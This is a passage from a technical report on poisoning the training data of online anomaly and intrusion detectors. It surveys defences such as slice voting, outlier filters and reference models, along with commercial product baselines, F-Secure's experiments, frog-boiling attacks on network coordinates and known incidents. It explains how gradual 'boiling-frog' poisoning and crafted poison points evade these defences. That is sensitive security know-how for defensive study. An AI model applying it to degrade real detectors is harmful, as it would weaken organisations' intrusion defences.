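3. Discard a packet if the share of models that flag it exceeds a limit *V*.
4. Train the detector on the remaining packets.

A model whose slice contained the attack will accept it, but the others will flag it. The vote therefore removes the attack if the fraction of poisoned slices is below 1 − *V*.

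Cretu and colleagues tested this on 500 hours of traffic to three servers, with 100 slices of three hours each. Before cleaning, Anagram, a detector that records the byte sequences found in normal packets, caught none of the attacks because the same ones had occurred in its training data. After cleaning, it caught all of them, but its false positive rate rose from at most 0.07% to between 0.10% and 0.34%. PAYL's detection rate improved less, rising from 40% to 61% on one server, partly because some attacks have the same mix of bytes as normal traffic, which cleaner training data cannot change.

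Voting fails when most slices contain the poison. For example, suppose the data from the retraining examples, with a harmless mean of 100, a standard deviation of 10 and a clean threshold of 130, is split into ten slices. If *V* = 0.35, the vote discards a value when at least four of the ten models flag it. A model trained on a clean slice flags 140, but if the attacker supplies 10% of a slice's values, all equal to 140, that slice's threshold rises to about 150 and its model accepts them. If three slices are poisoned, seven models flag 140 and the vote removes it, but if seven are poisoned, only three models flag it and every copy stays. The final model then has a threshold of about 145 and accepts 140.

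Cretu and colleagues found the same weakness when they put one attack packet into every slice and into the data for the final model. Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. But the attacker has to repeat the same content. When the researchers instead put 20 differently disguised pieces of attack code into each slice, all the small models still flagged new samples.

As a remedy, they let sites exchange models of the data each had discarded, which tested the comparison between sites suggested earlier. If another site had caught the attack, the poisoned site could remove it from its own data, and detection returned to 100%. The faster of two methods roughly doubled the false positive rate, while the slower one did not increase it. However, a dishonest site could submit ordinary traffic as abnormal so that the other sites stop learning from that traffic.

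Slice voting delays a boiling-frog attack because models from before the attack flag the later chaff. If an operator kept a rolling set of 100 three-hour slices with *V* = 0.35, the attacker would have to maintain each new level of chaff for about eight days before the detector learned it. The detector would take just as long to learn legitimate changes.

Wang and Feizi have their models vote on each classification rather than during data cleaning. With 24 monthly models, they proved that attacks lasting as long as six to nine months would not change the result for a sizeable share of headlines. The effect of using older data varied by subject. A model trained on the latest month classified 59% of world-news headlines correctly, compared with 26% for one trained on the latest twelve months. For travel headlines, the longer period raised accuracy from 52% to 62%.

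### Outlier removal

Self-filtering is a form of outlier removal in which the filter changes with the model. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) instead builds the filter from trusted data. The filter discards a new example if its distance from trusted examples with the same label exceeds, for example, that of 99% of the trusted examples.

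Paudice and colleagues tested their filter on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Poison equal to 20% of the training data raised the error rate from 4% to 39%, and the filter brought it down to 7%. On clean data, the filter barely affected accuracy. However, the trusted set and the training set each had 800 images, while the method is meant for operators who can check only a small fraction of their data.

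The attack was also easy to filter because it placed poison far from real data. When the attacker instead gave real emails the wrong labels, the filter reduced a spam classifier's error only from 18.0% to 14.9%, still above the error of about 11% without an attack. Harmless-looking chaff is similarly hard to filter because it also lies among ordinary data.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to get past five filters, each of which discarded the most unusual 5% of the training data in each class. Each filter used a different measure of how unusual a point was: its distance from the average of its class, its distance from its nearest neighbours, the size of its residual (as in the PCA detector), its position along the line between the classes, or how badly a model fit it.

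The attacks group poison points in a few places so that each has close neighbours. An attacker can defeat LOF the same way. The attacks then search for the most harmful positions that the remaining filters allow. Adding 3% poison raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's error from 12% to 29%, whichever of the five filters the defender used.

Koh and colleagues proved that, for two common linear classifiers and a fixed filter, an attacker can concentrate the poison in copies of just two points and still achieve anything that the same total number of scattered points could. Deleting duplicates wouldn't help much, because the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

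The results varied by dataset. The same kind of attack had almost no effect on the classifier for 1s and 7s. Earlier work had proved that two of the filters limit the damage from small amounts of poison on that dataset. The attacker in these tests knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method. Even so, the tests show that a filter's success against one attack is little evidence that it will stop an attack designed to evade it.

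Koh and colleagues call it essential to filter points by their distance from the class average, because without this filter an attacker could change the model arbitrarily. But the filter limits each point individually, not the combined effect of many. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) attributes the failures of such filters to the assumption that poison lies far from clean data. In a test reported in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), discarding the 5% of examples furthest from the average removed none of the poison from two backdoor attacks.

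Refitting an online detector's filter at each update gives the filter the same weakness as self-filtering, but a fixed filter rejects data that reflects legitimate changes until someone collects new trusted examples.

### Rejecting data that worsens the model

Another check measures an observation's effect on the model instead of how unusual it looks. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed this check, called Reject On Negative Impact, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). They train a spam filter on 20 emails with and without the email under test, and count the errors on 50 others. They repeat this with five different samples and reject the email if it makes the filter significantly worse.

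The check was tested against a dictionary attack, in which spam containing tens of thousands of ordinary words teaches the filter to block legitimate mail. It identified every attack email and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack email caused the filter to misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while ordinary spam caused at most 4.4 more. This was a small preliminary test of an attack in which a single email does obvious damage.

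The check failed against a focused attack, which uses words from one particular email that the attacker wants to block. The damage affects only that future email, so the check cannot detect it using existing emails. Paudice and colleagues also note that the check is computationally demanding, because the operator has to retrain and test the model for every observation.

A boiling-frog attack combines both difficulties. One accepted count of 260 raises the example server's mean by only 0.04 requests, too little for any test to detect. An operator could test a whole day's data at once, but the result would then depend on the trusted data. Testing on harmless traffic measures only false alarms, and poisoning that widens the accepted region reduces false alarms, so the poisoned data would pass. The test can detect the harm only if the trusted set also contains attacks similar to the one the attacker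 is planning.

Legitimate changes in traffic could also fail the test. After the first day of the eight-day attack, the mean is about 220, and a day of old traffic averaging 200 would set off about 33 alarms instead of four. Genuine growth of 20 requests a minute would give the same result, and rejecting it would leave the detector out of date.

### Limits on each source

The attacker's share of the training data, ν, limits how far slow poisoning can shift an averaging detector, so capping how much data each source can contribute forces the attacker to use more sources. If each internet address could supply at most 0.1% of the training requests, an attacker would have to send poison from at least 152 addresses to reach the 15.2% share needed for the WebDAV exploit.

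A detector that learns from traffic totals needs to limit each address's contribution before adding up the requests. If the example server counted at most two requests per address per minute for training, an attacker would need at least 80 addresses to raise the learned mean by 160 requests per minute. The alarm would still use the full count, so the limit wouldn't hide a flood.

These are original calculations, and there appears to be no published test of such limits on an online anomaly detector. An attacker can get around them by using more sources. Wang and Feizi note that one attacker can pose as many users, and renting a botnet of a few hundred machines would defeat either limit above. Limits work better where a new identity is expensive, for example because it requires a physical meter or a paid account. F-Secure's *poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* describes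 a related approach that screens each client's contribution before adding it to a shared model.

A limit also gives too little weight to large legitimate sources. If a company's 5,000 employees share one address, the detector learns little from them and may treat their normal traffic as unusual. The operator can exempt that address, but the exemption also covers an attacker who controls a computer inside the company.

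### Checks before deployment

An operator can also inspect each newly trained model before using it. The simplest check compares this candidate with the current model. In the eight-day attack, each night's candidate has a mean about 20 requests higher than the current model's. If the operator rejected only updates that moved the mean by more than 25 requests, all eight would pass.

Applying the same limit to a reference model saved before the attack would block the second update, which would bring the total shift to 40. The operator would then have to find out whether the growth was legitimate and, if so, approve a new reference. An attacker would have to get past seven reviews to shift the mean by 160, because each approval would allow a further shift of at most 25 requests. The protection depends on how carefully people review the changes, and legitimate growth beyond the limit also delays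 updates until someone approves a new reference.

Replaying known attacks tests more directly whether poisoning has made the detector miss them. A flood of 400 requests a minute scores 200 on the clean model, and the alarm threshold is 60. Under poisoning, the score falls by about 20 each night and reaches the threshold on the seventh. Recording the score lets the operator see the decline from the first night, whereas checking only whether the flood raises an alarm gives almost no warning.

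For the backbone detector, the operator could add a simulated flood to each of Abilene's 144 flows in turn and count how many floods the candidate misses. Nelson measured the damage from poisoning in a similar way. Looking at each flow separately matters because an average over all 144 could hide severe damage to one.

An attacker can defeat replay by using an attack that isn't in the replayed collection. This is easiest against flexible detectors, since poisoning an autoencoder or DBSCAN can hide one attack while leaving others detectable. Replay slows adaptation only when the score of a replayed attack falls, but legitimate traffic growth also lowers the score of a replayed flood.

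In *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) tested how much validation helps in adaptive intrusion detection. They argue that a drift alarm shows only that traffic has changed, not that a retrained model is better. Their validation step compares the retrained model with the current one on a small set of labelled traffic and deploys the retrained model only if it does better.

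Validation helped when the candidate model had been trained on only 512 examples per class, about a quarter as many as the current model, but it gave no average benefit when both models had about 2,000 per class and each had its own preprocessing. Increasing the candidate's training data to that level improved balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on attacks and on harmless traffic) by 0.38 to 1.67 percentage points on the three datasets. In 13 replays of real traffic in time order, always deploying the new model was never worse overall than never updating.

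However, their decision problem includes drift but no attacker who poisons the training data. The results suggest that validation adds little to ordinary updates when candidates have enough data, but they don't measure its value against poisoning. The backdoor attack on replay memory showed that high accuracy on the test set does not rule out poisoning.

If a check finds a problem after deployment, the operator can return to an earlier version of the detector. This works well after a sudden attack, because the previous version is probably clean, but after a slow attack that version may be poisoned too. At the end of the eight-day attack, going back four nights would leave the mean near 280. The operator also has to remove the chaff from the training window, or the detector will learn it again at the next update. Returning to a version from before the attack also discards legitimate changes,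 so the detector will raise more false alarms until it has relearned them from clean data.

### Certified bounds for repeated updates

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can do more than a certain amount of damage. Most such proofs assume that the attacker chooses all the poison before training. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) instead allows the attacker to watch every update and choose the next poison point accordingly. Each new point is poison with probability ν, and the attacker must choose the poison points from a fixed set.

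Let *H*(θ) be the harm when the model's parameters are θ, and let θ′ be the parameters after the next update. The analyst chooses any function λ of the parameters and finds the largest possible value of

*H*(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ)

over all parameters and all allowed poison points, where E is the expected value. Over many updates, the rises and falls in λ cancel out, so the average harm cannot exceed this maximum.

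Consider a detector whose centre moves a fraction η of the way towards each new point. Let harm be the displacement *D*, and let poison lie at most one radius from the harmless mean. An update then changes *D* by at most η(ν − *D*) on average. Choosing λ = *D*/η gives

*D* + (ν − *D*) = ν.

The average displacement therefore cannot exceed ν radii, however the attacker reacts. This worked example is an original calculation. With ν = 5% the bound is 0.05 radii, close to the 0.053 given by Kloft and Laskov's formula. Their bound is slightly higher because the region their attacker can choose from moves with the centre.

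Bose and colleagues calculated bounds of this kind for estimating an average and for linear classifiers. In image-classification tests with 1% to 5% poison, the damage from three practical attacks always stayed below the bound. Bose and colleagues also used the bounds to choose settings such as the learning rate, balancing accuracy on clean data against resistance to poisoning. A lower learning rate makes the model adapt more slowly.

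The bound shares two weaknesses with Kloft and Laskov's ceiling. It assumes that harmless data do not drift, and it limits only the average harm. Bose and colleagues leave deep networks for future work.

They describe Wang and Feizi's guarantee as covering an attacker who does not adapt. But the proof allows any data in the attacked periods, so the guarantee should also hold for an attacker who reacts to each new model. Self-filtering would weaken the part of the guarantee that depends on how long the attack lasts, because a poisoned model could keep selecting training data for later models after the attacker has stopped.

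### Slow and sudden poisoning

| Safeguard | Sudden poisoning | Slow poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Slice voting | Removes poison found in a minority of slices | Delays it until most slices contain the poison |
| Outlier filter refitted at each update | Removes distant points | Has little effect, because the filter moves too |
| Fixed outlier filter from trusted data | Removes distant points | Limits the total shift |
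| Rejection on negative impact | Works if single observations do visible harm | Misses small steps |
| Limit per source | Limits the attacker's share | Limits the total shift if the attacker has few identities |
| Comparison with the current model | Catches large jumps | Misses small steps |
| Comparison with an old reference | Catches large jumps | Catches the accumulated shift |
| Replay of known attacks | Catches lost detection of those attacks | Can give early warning if the operator tracks scores |
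| Return to an earlier version | Usually restores a clean model | Needs a version from before the attack began |

The safeguards that work best against slow poisoning compare new data or models with something the attacker cannot gradually change, such as trusted examples, an old model or a set of stored attacks. Legitimate changes also trigger these checks, so an operator must repeatedly decide when to update the reference. For most networks, the most promising additions are keeping an old model as a reference and replaying stored attacks with recorded scores, since neither has to block every unusual observation. This judgement is based on how the attacks work, because no published experiment appears to have tested the two together against an attacker who knows about them.

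## Which deployed products learn from live traffic, and has one been poisoned?

Several large companies sell security products that learn a model of normal activity, usually called a baseline, from their customers' live data. Many of these companies publish how much past data a baseline uses, but they publish much less about how they keep an attacker's data out of it.

### Products that learn a baseline

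User-behaviour analytics looks for accounts that behave unusually, for example because an intruder has stolen a password. Microsoft Sentinel, which collects and analyses an organisation's security logs, compares each user with their own history, their colleagues and the whole organisation. Microsoft's documentation from about 2024 lists a separate time window for each kind of activity, such as 5 days for spotting an unusual number of new devices and 180 days for spotting an action that a user has never performed before. Sentinel also has machine-learning rules for detecting events such as bursts of failed logins. Skyhigh Security's *Frequently Asked Questions About Anomalies* describes a similar product for cloud services.

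Cloud threat detection monitors the commands customers send to a cloud provider, such as requests to create a server or change a password. AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty introduces new machine learning capability* (2021) announced a detector that "continuously models" these commands within each customer's account.

Other products learn a website's normal traffic so that they can recognise a denial-of-service flood. Cloudflare's *Adaptive DDoS Protection* describes one, and AWS sells another, Shield Advanced. Web firewalls, which filter requests before they reach a site, now include similar models. Google Cloud's *Adaptive Protection overview* describes a firewall feature that detects unusual traffic, identifies what the suspicious requests have in common and writes a rule to block them.

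| Product | Published learning period and updates |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Sentinel, user behaviour | 5 to 180 days of past data; Sentinel computes the baseline each time it uses it |
| Microsoft Sentinel, machine-learning rules | Typically the previous 7 to 21 days |
| Skyhigh Security, user behaviour | 30 days for a new user; new thresholds every two months |
| Cloudflare, denial-of-service protection | The past seven days, recalculated daily |
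| AWS Shield Advanced, denial-of-service protection | Between 24 hours and 30 days before the baseline is reliable |
| AWS web firewall, rules against floods | A first baseline within 15 minutes |

AWS announced changes to Shield Advanced in 2026, so its figures may describe an earlier version.

These periods range from minutes to half a year. A longer window slows poisoning, but it also slows the detector's response to legitimate change. The attacker's share of the data matters too. An intruder who has taken over a little-used account may supply most of that account's recent history but supplies only a tiny part of the whole organisation's, so comparing users with their colleagues should make poisoning harder. One of Cloudflare's profiles records the browsers and other programs that send requests. Cloudflare builds it from traffic across its entire network, so an attacker would need far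 more traffic to have the same influence.

### What customers can control

Most of the published settings affect alarms, not learning. Administrators can adjust the thresholds of many Microsoft Sentinel rules and test new settings against the old ones before using them. They can also switch user-behaviour analytics on or off and exclude particular users from a rule about new local accounts. Cloudflare's customers can change the rules' sensitivity and what happens to flagged traffic, which the rules only log by default.

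AWS customers can influence what Shield Advanced learns by choosing when it starts learning. AWS advises them to start it at least 24 hours before any event likely to cause unusual traffic, and says detection is most accurate after 30 days of normal traffic. Customers would need some other way to know whether traffic was normal during those 30 days.

Cloudflare documents two measures that could limit poisoning. It discards the highest 5% of traffic rates before calculating a profile, a simple robust method that keeps a brief surge from setting the baseline. An apparently older version of its documentation also states that the profile counts only ["legitimate (non-attack) requests"]. How much that helps depends on how Cloudflare identifies them. If it relies on the current profile, this is self-filtering, with the weakness described earlier. Independent evidence, such as the known addresses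 of a botnet, would make it harder for an attacker to shift the profile gradually.

Microsoft's reference pages on Sentinel's baselines and Cloudflare's page on adaptive protection describe no way to freeze a baseline, restore an earlier one or exclude a week of bad data. Microsoft's pages don't specify whether Sentinel removes activity from later baselines after an analyst confirms it as malicious. None of these pages gives results from poisoning tests. The companies may have protections they describe elsewhere or keep secret, but a customer can't judge from these pages how well the products would resist a boiling-frog attack.

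### F-Secure's process-launch detector

The Finnish security company F-Secure published an unusually detailed study of poisoning that used data from customers' computers. Its detector looks for unusual pairs of programs in which one starts the other. Microsoft Word often starts other programs, and many programs start the Windows command prompt, but Word rarely starts the command prompt. When it does, the cause may be a malicious document.

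Each computer counts how often every program starts every other program and regularly sends its counts to a central server. The server adds them up and sends the pooled model back to all the computers. Leaving out some small constants, the score for program *A* starting program *B* is

score = *N* × *n*(*A*,*B*) / [*n*(*A*) × *n*(*B*)],

where *N* is the total number of launches, *n*(*A*,*B*) is how often *A* started *B*, *n*(*A*) is how often *A* started anything and *n*(*B*) is how often anything started *B*. A low score means that two common programs rarely occur in this combination. The detector sets thresholds below which 10%, 1%, 0.1% and so on of all launches fall, and each threshold marks a higher level of suspicion.

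Suppose the pooled data contain a million launches, *A* started 10,000 programs and *B* was started 20,000 times. If the two were unrelated, *A* would have started *B* about 200 times. If it did so only twice, the score is 2/200, or 0.01. An attacker who reports 200 false launches of *B* by *A* raises the score to about 0.98. In this example, calculated for this report, the score rises so much because the attacker supplies 99% of the launches for this combination, though only 0.02% of all launches.

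In *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training*, Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal (2020) tested three kinds of poisoning on a day's data from 247 computers, covering 22.5 million launches. The attacker controlled one computer and could see the previous pooled model. The simplest method inflated the count for the combination the attacker planned to use. It worked about half the time when the attacker added exactly the number calculated from the previous model, and every time with a 20% margin. Reporting negative counts for the two programs worked in 70% to 80% of cases, but the server can block this by rejecting negative numbers.

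The attacker could also lower the thresholds by adding many other rare combinations while leaving the planned one alone. In one test, 9,047 false launches, or 0.04% of the total, reduced the target's suspicion by two levels. The average computer reported about 91,000 launches a day, so these would be easy to overlook. In another test, reducing suspicion by three levels took 345,466 false launches, nearly four times an average computer's daily total, although one unusually busy computer reported 5.6 million.

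### F-Secure's defences

Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020), in *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, compared defences on reports from 3,149 computers. They chose five suspicious combinations that had each appeared on at most five computers that day. When one attacker inflated the counts, all five combinations stayed at a high level of suspicion if the server used a calculation based on the median instead of a simple sum. With five attackers, four of the combinations dropped to the lowest level, and with ten attackers, or 0.3% of the computers, all five did.

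The median has a breakdown point of 50%, but here it covered only the computers that had reported the combination, so ten attackers outnumbered five honest computers. This problem is likely to affect any detector that pools counts of rare events, because the events an attacker wants to hide are usually rare among honest users. The median also made the detector less useful without an attack, changing the suspicion of common combinations by an average of 0.92 levels.

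The defence that worked best was a second anomaly detector, which checked each computer's report before the server added it to the total. It summarised each report in 18 numbers, recording for each of nine levels of suspicion the share of launches at that level and the largest share due to any single combination (Patel, 2021, *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment*). It then learned an ellipse around the normal reports and discarded any report outside it.

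In tests with 1,000 poisoned reports at a time, this filter caught all of them, whether the attacker inflated one count or added many rare combinations. When Marchal and colleagues spread the inflated count over 5 to 50 computers, the filter missed only one poisoned report, in one of the 50-computer tests.

The filter used different settings in different tests, so these results need some care. It caught the inflated counts at a setting that also discarded 6.1% of harmless reports. A more permissive setting discarded only 0.1% of harmless reports. In a smaller preliminary test, however, that setting missed 23 of 4,500 poisoned reports, and one missed report can be enough for an attacker who controls a single computer.

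The researchers then ran the filter at the permissive setting for three months on an experimental version of the detector that pooled more than 40,000 reports a day. The filter discarded about 40 reports a day, and that number stayed fairly stable without retraining. The filter may have kept working because its 18 numbers describe the overall shape of a report instead of particular programs.

The researchers examined 20 computers whose reports the filter had often discarded. Most were servers, machines with rare software or machines in the middle of an installation, but two were undergoing authorised break-in tests and one was being used to analyse malware. Without the filter, the detector would have learned from the malicious launches on these three machines, even though no attacker was trying to poison it.

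The study is good evidence that poisoning can work on realistic data, but F-Secure attacked its own experimental system, not a deployed product. The tests spread the poison over many computers rather than many days, so they do not show whether the filter would stop a boiling-frog attack. They also do not show whether it would stop an attacker who designed each report to stay inside the ellipse.

### Frog-boiling in network coordinates

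The file-sharing program Vuze used a network coordinate system, which lets computers estimate how long messages take to travel between them without measuring every pair. Each computer gives itself a position in an imaginary space, where distance represents travel time. In the widely used Vivaldi method, a computer regularly contacts others, asks for their positions and times their replies. It moves its own position away from the other computer's if the reply took longer than the positions predict, and closer if the reply was quicker.

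A malicious computer can disrupt this process by lying about its position. Researchers added anomaly detectors to reject suspicious reports, but *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2009) showed how to get past them. The attacker starts with a believable position and changes it slightly in each reply. The victim accepts each change, adjusts its own position a little and uses the accepted reports to judge the next one.

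*The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Heorhiadi and colleagues, 2011), a longer version of the work, tested the attack against three defences. The researchers ran most of the tests on PlanetLab, a worldwide network of research computers, and did not attack Vuze's users. One defence rejected reports that were too far from recent ones, allowing for each measurement's normal variation. After attackers had made up 11% of the network for just over six hours, the typical error in estimated travel times was 25%, compared with 12% without an attack. Random lies had caused an error of about 23% in a system with no defence, so the filter gave no real protection against the gradual attack.

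The attack's speed and effect depended on the size of its steps. With the same share of attackers, steps of 2 milliseconds took about four hours to have an effect, while steps of 5 or 10 took two. After 16 hours, steps of 10 milliseconds had raised the error to 60%, but steps of 50 or 100 had raised it to only 40%, and steps of 250 failed. An attacker who takes overly large steps has more reports rejected.

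The next defence was tested in a simulation where 8% of the network's computers were trusted. The trusted computers communicated only with one another and worked out how much error the others should expect. Attackers controlling 20% of the network still split it into two groups, and the filter flagged very few of their reports. By the end, a computer was on average 2.2 times as far from the centre of the other group as from the centre of its own. The typical error barely changed, so an operator watching that figure would have missed the attack. The rule for accepting reports depended partly on the trusted computers, but also on each computer's own recent errors, which the attackers could influence.

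The last defence, Veracity, had seven other computers check each reported position and accepted it if at least four found the error small enough. Attackers who controlled 15% of the network still split it into two groups. By the end, a computer was on average three times as far from the centre of the other group as from the centre of its own, and none of the attackers' reports had failed a check. Other researchers later designed a defence that tests whether the reported movements obey physical laws, and reported that it stopped frog-boiling on PlanetLab.

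This is strong evidence that gradual poisoning can defeat an anomaly detector on real computers connected over the internet. It is weaker evidence about intrusion detectors, because coordinate systems must rely on positions reported by unknown computers, while a network monitor can often measure traffic directly.

### Documented incidents

The clearest known cases of poisoning outside the laboratory involve spam filters and malware collections. In 2018, Elie Bursztein of Google reported that spammers had tried to mislead Gmail's filter by marking huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google had seen at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a 2020 case in which researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed a sudden rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had uploaded many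 altered copies of the same program to a malware-sharing site. Some of the copies didn't run but were still classified as ransomware.

In both cases, outsiders could directly influence the labels or samples that security companies learn from, so they did not need to shift a model of normal traffic gradually. The cases show that attackers will try poisoning when it takes little effort, but not that anyone has used a boiling-frog attack against a deployed anomaly detector.

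Much less has been reported about anomaly detectors. None of the studies discussed here documents a confirmed case of slow poisoning in a commercial anomaly detector, but nearly all of them are experiments, which would be unlikely to uncover one. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote in October 2020 that there had been almost no prominent news stories about data poisoning of any kind. Marchal and colleagues described knowledge of practical attacks on widely used machine-learning systems as "close to non-existent". Those statements are now six years old and don't cover anything that has happened since.

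### Why are so few cases known?

One explanation is that attackers have easier options. A poisoner has to find out roughly what the detector measures, supply enough data for long enough and avoid being caught. Many intruders can skip all this because their activity already looks normal. In the Windows malware experiments described earlier, disguised programs nearly always fooled detectors even without poisoning. Some commercial detectors also work badly already, so an attacker would gain little by poisoning them. Microsoft withdrew two of Sentinel's anomaly detections in March 2026 because their results were low quality.

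The other explanation is that victims don't notice the poisoning. In F-Secure's smaller threshold attack, Kirichenko and colleagues found that ordinary drift could easily have caused the same change in the model. Detectors often miss intrusions, so investigators may treat an undetected one as an ordinary miss. By the time they investigate, the poisoned data may have left the training window. Kirichenko and colleagues add that organisations rarely invest in defending against a threat until it has caused a serious incident, so few people may be looking for poisoning.

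However, an attack that is hard to notice at the time can still leave evidence. F-Secure's larger threshold attack changed the model enough that a simple check on the thresholds would have caught it. Harm from the subsequent intrusion also gives investigators a reason to review the logs.

The better-supported explanation is that attackers have easier routes, because experiments show that evasion often works and attackers in the Gmail case chose a low-effort form of poisoning. Undetected attacks remain possible, but a lack of traces is not evidence that they happened. Organisations could help settle the question by keeping old models. After an intrusion that raised no alarm, they could score the same activity with a model from several months earlier. If the old model flags it and the current one doesn't, something shifted the detector in between, and the stored traffic may show whether that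 was an attacker or ordinary change.
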